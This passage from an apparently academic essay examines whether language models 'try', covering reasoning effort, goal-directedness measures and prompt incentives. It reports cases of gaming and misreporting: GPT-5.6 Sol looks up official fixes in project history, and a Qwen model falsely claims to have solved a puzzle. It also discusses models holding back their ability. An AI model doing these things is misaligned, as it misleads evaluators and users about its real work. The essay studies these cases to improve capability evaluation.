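Zhang and colleagues got weaker results with other models. For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, power sampling gave 73.5%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary sampling and 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On AIME it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. This is less surprising given that the method favours probable text of any kind. It helps when the most probable text is a correct solution, but it will produce more questions if a question is most likely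 to be followed by another question.

### Whether a base model attempts anything

The view that base models only continue documents and never attempt a task fits some cases better than others. It is plausible for the question about Australia, which the same model can follow with a quiz, a common mistake or the right answer. It is much less plausible for the AIME problem where the base model missed an overlap, because we can hardly describe that mistake without mentioning the problem being solved. If the output was not an attempt, it is also unclear what Yue and colleagues were comparing when they asked which of two models could solve more problems.

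On a second view, a base model does attempt something, but only prediction. This fits how the model was trained, and it seems to fit Codex. But strictly speaking, the prediction is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, and the token that the sampling procedure selects is not a further guess. Also, when a model writes new text, there is no original document to match, so nothing would count as a correct prediction.

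A better version is that the model always aims to continue its prompt in a fitting way, which it can do well or badly. After ten correct sums, though, the fitting continuation of an eleventh is its correct answer, so aiming to continue the prompt and aiming to add correctly lead to the same output. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour can't separate aims in such a case. The two aims lead to different outputs when the examples contain a consistent mistake. If each of the ten answers is one too high, a model aiming at correct sums would still output 57 for 23 + 34, while a model aiming to continue the pattern would output 58. The Codex experiment is a less tidy version of this, and Codex followed the pattern to some extent.

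The third view is that a base model attempts whatever task its context determines. If the context contains ten correct sums, the task is to add, but if each sum is one too high, the task is to add the numbers and then add one more. This explains why a single example or a task instruction can make so much difference, and why the functions Codex wrote resembled the ones before them. Researchers who think a base model simulates characters would add that the context also determines who is doing the task.

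This view could excuse any failure. If Codex writes a bug, one can always say that the context set the task of writing buggy code. To avoid this, an evaluator has to state the task from the prompt alone, before looking at any output, and then test that statement by varying the prompt. Some prompts will fail the test because they don't set a single clear task. The bare question about Australia is one example, and the Codex prompts that combined buggy examples with an instruction to write correct code seem to set two conflicting tasks. In such cases, the first few tokens of the output can determine what the rest does, as "Alright" sometimes seems to, so one run can be an attempt while another from the same prompt is not.

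With that restriction, the third view explains the experiments best. It also suits recent base models, which, unlike Codex, were trained on many transcripts of conversations with AI assistants. In those transcripts, an answer usually follows a bare question, so a recent base model that answers a question may be continuing a document in which an assistant answers questions. The Qwen base model's tendency to continue a chat template supports this explanation, as does another group's finding, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that openings such as "Alright" come from the training data. The answer is still just as much an attempt, but base models are no longer a clean example of what prediction produces without any training on assistant conversations.

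### Testing prediction and context-fixed tasks

Prediction fails the test of specificity as well as the test of absence, which already rules it out as an analogue of trying. If predicting counted as trying, the quiz question, "Sydney" and "Canberra" would all be attempts at the same thing, so an evaluator could not use the aim of predicting to decide which of them are evidence of whether the model can name a capital. Prediction passes the test of subject more easily than any other candidate so far, because the network that predicts is also the network that training shaped.

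A task set by the context does better on absence and specificity, provided that the prompt is clear. If a prompt gives several questions about capitals with correct answers and then asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is a failed attempt, while another question is not an attempt. An evaluator who specifies the task from the prompt can tell whether an output is an attempt without knowing the capital, which satisfies independence. Attempts are easy to detect for sums, but harder to detect when the mistake is common in the training data. "Sydney" might be an error about Australia or a faithful continuation of a careless quiz. To check, the evaluator can put the question after several carefully written answers and see whether "Sydney" becomes rarer, as the Codex researchers did with code.

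The test of subject causes the most trouble, because the evaluator writes the examples that specify the task, while the ability is supposed to belong to the network. Zhang and colleagues supplied the word "Alright" in their experiment, and in the combined system a second model chose 4% of the tokens. The 13.2% accuracy after "Alright" can reasonably count as the base model's own, because a single word that is the same for every problem reveals none of the answers. The combined system's 18.4% accuracy can't be credited to the base model alone, because the second model chose tokens based on the particular problem. An evaluator who prompts a base model to attempt a task therefore has to check that the prompt only specifies the task and doesn't also help solve it.

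## Reasoning effort: experiments that vary the computation spent

An evaluator can also raise a model's score without changing the prompt, by letting the model compute for longer. We often judge how hard a pupil tried by how long she worked, and a language model's computation is easy to measure. This suggests that the more computation a model uses on a task, the harder it tries. On this view, a model that produces 10,000 reasoning tokens about 347 × 86 tries harder than one that produces 100, and a model that immediately leaves the calculation to the reader hardly tries.

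Because experimenters can often set the amount of computation themselves, they can test the conditional analysis fairly directly.

### Measures of computation

The most common measure of reasoning effort is the number of reasoning tokens. The model has some control over this number, because the reasoning normally ends when the model outputs a special token. But the developer's training determines when that tends to happen, and a user or developer can set a limit that cuts the reasoning off.

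The user chooses the effort setting, but the developer decides what each level does. OpenAI's levels run from none to max, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models. Levels with similar names can differ greatly between models. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), raising the setting never reduced a model's average number of reasoning tokens, but the highest average was 1,076 for Claude Opus 4.6 (at max) and 7,611 for GPT-5.2 (at xhigh).

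A user can also run the same question many times and keep an answer that passes a check. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared several runs without reasoning to one run with reasoning on MiniF2F, a set of mathematics problems whose proofs a program can check. The several runs solved 36.4% of the problems and the single run solved 34.8%, though the several runs used about a quarter as many tokens in total. The model therefore tried harder without reasoning if we count samples, but not if we count tokens.

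Money and time are cruder measures, since they also depend on the developer's prices and hardware. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found that turning reasoning off can make a task more expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. An evaluator who says that one run involved more effort than another therefore has to specify the measure.

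### What more computation achieves

More computation usually helps, with diminishing returns. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of spatial abilities in AI agents, ran Claude Opus 5 on 180 tasks at four effort settings.

| Effort setting | Output tokens per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 73,200 | 35.0% |
| Medium | 101,500 | 39.4% |
| High | 144,800 | 44.5% |
| Max | 249,900 | 50.6% |

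Raising the effort from low to medium added about 1.6 percentage points per 10,000 extra tokens, while raising it from high to max added about 0.6. The cost per task rose from $10.47 at low to $19.21 at max. *Exstill* quotes similar figures from DeepSeek for its V4.1-Flash model. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 took the model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

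The size of the gain depends on the task and the model. Between low and high effort, Opus 5 gained 9.5 points on *Mine Odyssey* but only 1.7 on the computer-use tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026), a gain small enough to be due to chance. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 points. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests judgment about scientific experiments, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, but Qwen3.8 reasoned at length and still scored low.

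Extra reasoning can also make a model's answers more consistent. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chains of statements that place one thing in front of or behind another, each in two equivalent presentations. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points and consistency between the two presentations by 16.8 points. Under a behavioural test that discards inconsistent answers, this gain would count as extra attempts, as it would with chain of thought.

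The simplest experiment on effort forces a model to continue after it would have stopped. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 hard questions with worked reasoning. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they suppressed the end marker and inserted the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the question after "Wait" and counted three. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this method raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. The improvement levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and forcing too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

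Two problems is a small gain, but it is the kind of evidence the conditional analysis requires. "Wait" contains no information about any particular problem, so the model apparently had the ability to solve those two and had stopped too soon.

### Longer reasoning and worse answers

Models do worse on some tasks when they reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but the prompt also contained irrelevant probabilities or computer code. On the prompts with probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% when it was asked to reason for longer. The reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant details, which took up much of the extra computation.

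This does not refute the proposal by itself, since people can also do worse when they try harder. A golfer who thinks about every muscle may miss an easy putt. But it means that a failure at maximum effort is not always the best evidence of what a model can do.

Other studies compare responses of different lengths to the same question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's shortest responses were up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than its longest. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that very short responses can also fail, with correct answers concentrated among short and moderately long ones.

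These comparisons do not show that length causes errors, because a run that finds the answer quickly can stop, while one that takes a wrong turn may go on searching. On logic puzzles, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they requested more reasoning from Opus 4 and o3-mini, but that longer responses were less accurate when the models chose the length themselves. The length a model chooses may therefore reflect how much trouble it was having.

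Sun and colleagues found that newer models also fail at higher effort on some tasks they solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 computer-terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, losing eight tasks and gaining five. However, the model attempted each task only once per setting, and a follow-up with four runs found such losses about as often as chance would produce them, so the losses are weak evidence that the extra effort did harm.

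There is better evidence that models reason needlessly. In an example from *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 used 619 tokens to answer "What is the answer of 1 plus 2?", including an imagined count on its fingers. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) reported that early reasoning models tended to produce more rounds of solution for easier mathematics problems. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that simple factual questions with numerical answers led four of five models to reason at length, probably because post-training had emphasised mathematics.

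Models in 2026 still use more computation than they need. On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, Sun and colleagues found that the highest setting used up to 42 times as much computation as the lowest. They conclude that an effort setting works more like a fixed multiplier than like a budget that the model draws on as needed. We would not say that a pupil who checked 1 + 2 by several methods had tried 42 times harder to add the numbers than a pupil who added them once.

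### Answers that precede the reasoning

Some reasoning tokens may contribute nothing because the model already has its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this by interrupting DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning and requiring an answer. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal states.

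On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, both methods often gave the final answer near the beginning of the reasoning, well before another language model could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged more gradually. Stopping the reasoning when the probe was confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Boppana and colleagues call the extra reasoning "performative".

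A probe can succeed even when a model has not settled on an answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. One probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. The readable information seemed to concern the next word more than the eventual choice. The final answer was easier to read with another model, task and type of probe, so Han and colleagues do not claim that their first result holds generally. Boppana and colleagues' interrupted runs are less open to this objection because the model has to give an answer.

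The timing also differs between kinds of decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict, before a model produced any reasoning, whether it would call a software tool. Altering the corresponding internal state reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that, in models that can either act or abstain, probes predicted the choice no better than a guess from the text until at least three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but were almost perfect by the end. The number of reasoning tokens doesn't indicate whether they produced the decision or followed it.

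### Fewer tokens on harder puzzles

If a model tries harder on harder problems, its reasoning on them should be longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple found that this happens only up to a point. They used puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

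As the puzzles grew, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini at first used more reasoning tokens. Near the size at which their accuracy fell almost to zero, they began to use fewer, even though most runs were well below the output limit. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models' reasoning scales. When they put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same sizes, so discovering the method was probably not the main difficulty.

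In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. In another puzzle, River Crossing, the solver must ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river. No actor may be left with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and scored them as failures.

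Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how long an answer a model could write more than how well it reasoned. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model stopped partway through the list and wrote that it was keeping the answer short. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked four models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

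The length limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where a full list of moves would take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they misjudge how much they can output and stop too early.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They maintain that their main findings stand. Models mostly failed at River Crossing with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. On the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that shortens its list of moves leaves out moves at the end, so an illegal move near the beginning looks like an ordinary mistake.

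They also reply that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. In any case, writing a program is a different task from carrying out the moves. Someone may know the rules of long multiplication and still get 347 × 86 wrong. Lawsen's result shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could have followed it for 255 moves by trying harder.

Two follow-up experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) support different sides. The first avoided the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Total tokens dropped there, partly because runs that go wrong early are short, but tokens per request dropped too. The second experiment used River Crossing with the unsolvable cases excluded, and the model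 handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four. It used the most tokens on the hardest cases, which were four and five pairs with a boat for three.

Lawsen was therefore right about the large River Crossing puzzles, while Shojaee and colleagues were right that output limits do not fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. These results are for models from 2025, and stronger models may not fail until the puzzles are larger. The more general question is why a model would use less computation on a problem that needs more.

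### Whether the models gave up

One explanation is that the models gave up. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the drop in tokens as implicit recognition that the puzzle was too hard. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports a similar drop in some newer models on mathematics problems. On failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens at the easiest of four difficulty levels and 73,900 at the hardest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 31,300 to 19,900. The models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, which the paper interprets as abandoning each line of reasoning sooner.

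In other studies, however, models did not appear to give up on problems they failed to solve. *OckBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning models generally used more tokens on harder problems, and often used many even on problems they almost never solved. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work on the Tower of Hanoi together, the pair began to fail at only four disks but kept using many tokens. In most trials, they moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution.

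A model may also stop early because it has lost track of the puzzle. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at seven disks by Qwen3-4B, running without extended reasoning. The model made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It continued with invalid moves up to move 63, then announced that all the disks were in place, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. If we saw only the token count and not this claim of success, we might think the model had given up halfway.

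A better test would force a model to continue, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with "Wait", at the puzzle sizes where its reasoning becomes shorter. If it then solved the puzzles, it had stopped too soon. If it kept making mistakes or repeating itself, its reasoning was probably short because it couldn't solve them. Shojaee and colleagues did test more samples, and the models still failed on the largest puzzles. That counts somewhat against the idea that they only needed more computation, but each extra sample could also have stopped early.

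A model that gives up may still have tried. If a pupil works on a problem for five minutes, sees that it is beyond her and stops, she has tried it, and her failure is some evidence that she can't do it. Her failure is much weaker evidence if she stops because writing out 255 moves is tedious. She might write the same amount in either case, so an evaluator needs to know why the work stopped.

### Human solution times

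In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues argue that models may reason at greater length on the same problems that take people longer. In replies to critics, they argue that this match deserves an explanation even if the reasoning text doesn't faithfully describe how the model got its answer.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested whether people's response times correlate with models' token counts on problems about choosing the best explanation. Longer questions take people longer to read, so the analysis controlled for question length in both measures. A clear correlation remained for GPT-OSS-120B.

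Such a correlation shows that reasoning length tracks how much work a problem requires. It is weaker evidence of trying, because a pupil who tries equally hard throughout an exam will still spend longer on the harder questions. A better test of trying would hold the problem fixed and vary the effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) varied the effort setting for two GPT-OSS models and found that this did not affect how well the amount of reasoning they did matched the amount people did.

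If an effort setting acts as a fixed multiplier, as Sun and colleagues suggest, changing it should not affect the correlation between token counts and human times. Suppose a model uses 100, 200 and 400 tokens on three problems at low effort, and 300, 600 and 1,200 at high effort. It uses three times as many tokens at high effort, but the correlation with human times is the same.

### How much effort is enough

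An evaluator has to decide how much computation counts as trying hard enough before she can say that a model would succeed if it tried. Suppose model A scores 60% on a test with a small computation budget and 65% with a large one, while model B scores 40% and 80%. Which model counts as more capable depends on the budget she chooses.

Suppose the budgets are 1,000 and 16,000 reasoning tokens, and each doubling of the budget adds a fixed number of points to each model's score. Over the four doublings, A gains 1.25 points each time and B gains 10. B overtakes A at about 4,900 tokens, where both score 63%. The order also depends on whether the budget is measured in tokens or money. If B's tokens cost five times as much as A's, the money that buys 16,000 tokens from A buys only 3,200 from B. At that budget, A scores 65% and B about 57%.

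In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes with reasoning off, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium. Alibaba's Qwen models solved 11 to 15. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.4 only with reasoning off would think it roughly as good at mazes as Qwen. The Claude models solved between 2 and 6 at every setting, so allowing more reasoning does not always reveal a hidden ability.

Harding and Sharadin would compare each model at its best, which favours B. But without a limit on the number of samples, even UNIFORM, their random model, would eventually produce the right answer. An evaluator could instead increase the budget until the score stops rising. But Opus 5 was still improving on *Mine Odyssey* at its highest setting, so the available settings may not reach that point. The evaluator could also let the model decide when to stop, but the experiment with "Wait" suggests that a model can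 stop too early.

Sun and colleagues recommend that users start at the lowest effort and raise it only after a check shows the answer is wrong. In their tests, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. The advice is sensible for users, but it would be a poor definition of trying enough, because whether the model had tried enough would depend on whether it had succeeded.

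A more workable solution is to include the budget in the ability claim, as we do when we say that someone can run a mile in four minutes. We can say "B scores 80% with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens" without deciding how much effort counts as trying. The right budget then depends on the use, since a well-funded group with a stolen model could spend far more than most customers. The budget is a background condition, so something else has to determine whether the model used it to attempt the task.

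### Computation and the five tests

Computation does well on independence, because anyone can count tokens without knowing whether the answer is right. It is also fairly easy to detect, because the provider of a commercial model usually reports the length of its reasoning on the bill, even though users often can't read the reasoning itself.

The test of absence is harder to pass. Every output takes some computation, including a refusal or a textbook continuation, so an evaluator would have to set a minimum that counts as an attempt. Any minimum would misclassify some outputs. A model that outputs "29,842" with no reasoning tokens has surely attempted 347 × 86, and a model may use thousands of tokens before declining a task.

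On the test of subject, the network does the computing, but other parties partly control how much it does. A user who selects max effort or a researcher who inserts "Wait" can naturally be described as trying harder to get an answer out of the model. They resemble a coach pushing a runner, except that the user or researcher directly changes how much work the model does.

Computation fails most clearly on specificity because a model can use it for something other than the assigned task. Sun and colleagues found an example in tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol had to fix faults in real programs. The project history sometimes contained the official fix, and the model used some of the extra computation at higher effort to find it. It read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from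 77.3% to 59.1%.

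## Unused ability: experiments on goal-directedness and incentives

Counting tokens shows how much a model computed, but not how much of its ability it applied to the task. With people, we sometimes judge this by the shortfall between what they did and what they could have done. If a pupil solves nearly every problem of some kind at home but only half in class, we suspect she wasn't trying her hardest in class.

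Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, apply this idea to language models. Their measure of goal-directedness compares three average scores on a task:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

"Actual" is the model's score, "random" is the score from choosing actions at random, and "full use" is the score the model would get if it used all its relevant abilities. Suppose random play scores 10, full use would score 18, and the model scores 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 10) / (18 − 10), or 0.75. A value of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A value above 1 means the evaluator misjudged its abilities.

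A weak model can therefore get a perfect value. If it would score only 12 by fully using its abilities, and it does score 12, its goal-directedness is 1, even though the model that scored 16 did better. Nobody can observe the score a model would get by fully using its abilities, so the evaluator has to estimate it.

### Building towers from noisy measurements

Everitt and colleagues made their estimates by splitting tasks into parts. In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure any block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the model in the prompt that the readings might be noisy and that repeating them would help.

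If one block is 10 cm tall and another is 9 cm, single readings will make the shorter one look taller about 23% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each block reduces this to about 1%.

To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers had it estimate one block's height as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated the full task 10,000 times. Each simulation added errors of the recorded sizes to the true heights, picked the two blocks that looked tallest and calculated the true height of their tower. The average of these heights was the score expected if the model made full use of its measuring ability.

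In another task, the model received the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers move by move, while the environment sometimes replaced its move with a random one or inserted a passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building. Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks.

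All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the larger task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then continued without taking any more. The towers it built were not the best possible.

Taking fewer readings can also be sensible. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower without needing to measure the other two again. Taking fewer readings doesn't in itself lower the score, because the formula scores the towers and not the number of readings, but most models did not build the best towers.

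Several models reached full goal-directedness when they only had to plan two towers, but none clearly did so on the two tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that Everitt and colleagues could not be certain they fell short. Goal-directedness was also distinct from success in these results. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly as a subtask, but they did no better than the other models when they had to plan and build, so their goal-directedness was lower.

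The models ranked similarly on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of how readily they rebuilt a collapsed tower. This suggests the measure captures something fairly stable about each model, though only within one simple environment. Everitt and colleagues think hundreds of tasks in many domains would be needed to establish this.

Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, on mazes that it moved through one step at a time. The paper compared the model's steps with the best possible steps rather than using Everitt's formula. The model chose worse steps in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls,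 which could be due to limited ability. Reflecting or rotating a maze made no significant difference, which is what Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test would require of a model aiming at the exit.

Another experiment gives better evidence of a lapse in goal-directedness. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the exit every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It is still unclear whether current reasoning models would also take too few readings of the blocks.

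### Other explanations of the shortfall

A model may do worse on a larger task because it has to process more text. Everitt and colleagues tested this by giving the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

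The larger task might also require the ability to combine the parts. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring before stacking. But on three of the four tasks, some models reliably considered more than one arrangement only after the researchers added a hint to the prompt. Deciding when the readings are good enough to choose between blocks may also be a skill, and estimating one block's height does not fully test it.

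A third possibility is that the model had other aims. Developers may train models to keep their outputs short, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the more general problem of how finely to specify a goal. For example, a tennis player may want to win the match or to win it within a certain time. If the model's goal was to build a tall tower in a few steps, taking one reading per block may have used its abilities almost fully.

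Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for the tower task, because the prompt stated the goal and set no limit on readings. An evaluator can measure how far a model falls short of that goal without knowing what else it was aiming at. But it would be a mistake to call the shortfall a lack of trying without naming the goal.

### Tips, threats and encouragement

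If a model is holding back, encouragement should improve its performance. Everitt and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the two-block tower. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it. Even with encouragement, the model stayed far below its estimated full ability. This shortfall is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same model came close to full goal-directedness, unless the gap was mostly in the runs with more blocks.

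Users had been trying similar tricks for some time. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds emotional sentences to a prompt to improve the answers. After a social media post claimed that models respond better when offered a tip, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with tips of up to $1,000 and with a statement that there would be no tip.

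Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, ran a larger test for the Wharton School's Prompting Science reports. They compared a plain prompt with eight variations, including tips of $1,000 and a trillion dollars, a threat to punch the model and a threat to kick a puppy. Five models answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times under every prompt.

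Testing eight variations on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt for each set of questions. Five were statistically significant for science and ten for engineering, compared with about two expected by chance in each set. All but one of these 15 involved the two Gemini models, and most of the effects were small. The largest improvement, nearly 10 percentage points, came from telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. A prompt written as an email threatening to shut the model down lowered the Gemini models' scores because the models responded to the email instead of the question.

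Meincke and colleagues also report that some prompts changed accuracy on individual questions by as much as 36 points. But with 25 runs per prompt, if a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy under two identical prompts will differ by at least that much in 1 to 2% of comparisons. They made thousands of such comparisons, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

Later work also found small effects. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional openings usually changed average accuracy only slightly, and that the effect varied with the task, the model and the emotion. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), human-written encouragement raised accuracy by about 2.2% and model-written encouragement by about 0.6%.

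These results do not show that the models were already trying their hardest. No amount of money will help a person who doesn't know any chemistry answer chemistry questions, so an exam is a poor test of incentives. Measuring blocks is a better test because a model can usually do better by taking more readings. It is also unclear why a tip would motivate a system that has no use for money. If tips do work, it may be because careful answers follow such offers more often in the training data.

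Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, put ten motivating or demotivating statements before about 1,300 varied tasks and tested five models from 2024 and 2025. Another language model graded the responses for quality and apparent effort. Statements that the task was meaningless or futile reliably led to shorter responses with lower grades, while encouragement and rewards had mixed effects. For four of the five models, threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain.

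One explanation is that the models normally work near their limit, so a prompt can lower their effort more easily than raise it. But the statement about futility included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which a model could treat as an instruction. A brief answer would then be what the user seems to want, so the prompt may have changed the task rather than how hard the model tried.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated positively with performance, at 0.33 to 0.41 on average. This is weak evidence that motivation improved performance, because the ratings partly reflected ability. The models gave higher ratings to tasks at which they rated their own mastery highly, and their explanations for low ratings sometimes mentioned not being capable of the task. A model might therefore report low motivation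 because it expects to do badly.

### The circle between ability and trying

The conditional analysis defines a model's ability as what it would succeed at if it tried. Everitt's formula measures trying by how much of its ability a model uses. If we accept both as definitions, neither is informative, because we can't find out whether a model tried without knowing what it can do, and we can't find out what it can do without knowing what happens when it tries.

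Everitt and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by assuming that small subtasks require less goal-directedness than large tasks. This is plausible, since a pupil who gives up on a long problem may still do the steps when asked for each one separately. They argue that their results support the assumption, because if it were false, either the models would have appeared fully goal-directed or the length of the text would have explained the shortfall.

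The results suggest that models used more of their ability on the subtasks, but not that they used all of it. Suppose the model in the first example was also holding back on its subtasks and could have scored 20. Its goal-directedness would then be 6 / 10, or 0.6, not 0.75. If it held back equally on the subtasks and the full task, the estimate for full use would be 16, and its goal-directedness would be 1. The formula can give the same score to a model that always holds back equally and a less able model that does its best.

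A model that performs at some level on the subtasks must have at least that much ability, so holding back on them can only make its goal-directedness look too high. If the parts combine as the simulation assumes, the 0.75 is an upper limit. The evaluator can then conclude that the model didn't use its full ability, but she couldn't conclude from a value of 1 that it tried its hardest. If combining the parts is a separate ability that the model lacks, the model may have tried harder than the value suggests.

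### Estimating ability and trying together

Estimating both quantities at once does not remove the circularity, because different pairs of values fit the same result. Under the formula, a model's gain over random play is its full potential gain multiplied by the share of its ability it uses. In the example the gain is 6, which could be 0.75 of 8, 0.6 of 10 or 0.5 of 12. Testing the model under another prompt gives a second equation but adds a second unknown share.

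Suppose that encouragement raises the model's score from 16 to 17 without adding to its ability. Its gain over random play rises from 6 to 7, so it is using a sixth more of its ability. However, the share it uses could have risen from 0.75 to 0.875 or from 0.6 to 0.7. Experiments like this can measure changes in trying, but finding the level of trying requires at least one condition in which the evaluator knows how hard the model tried.

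Statistical models of testing have the same problem. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, often gives the probability of a right answer as 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply success depends on the difference between them. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that θ is a quantity defined by the statistical model, not the share of questions someone gets right. The formula has no separate term for trying, so an able test-taker who always holds back gets a lower θ.

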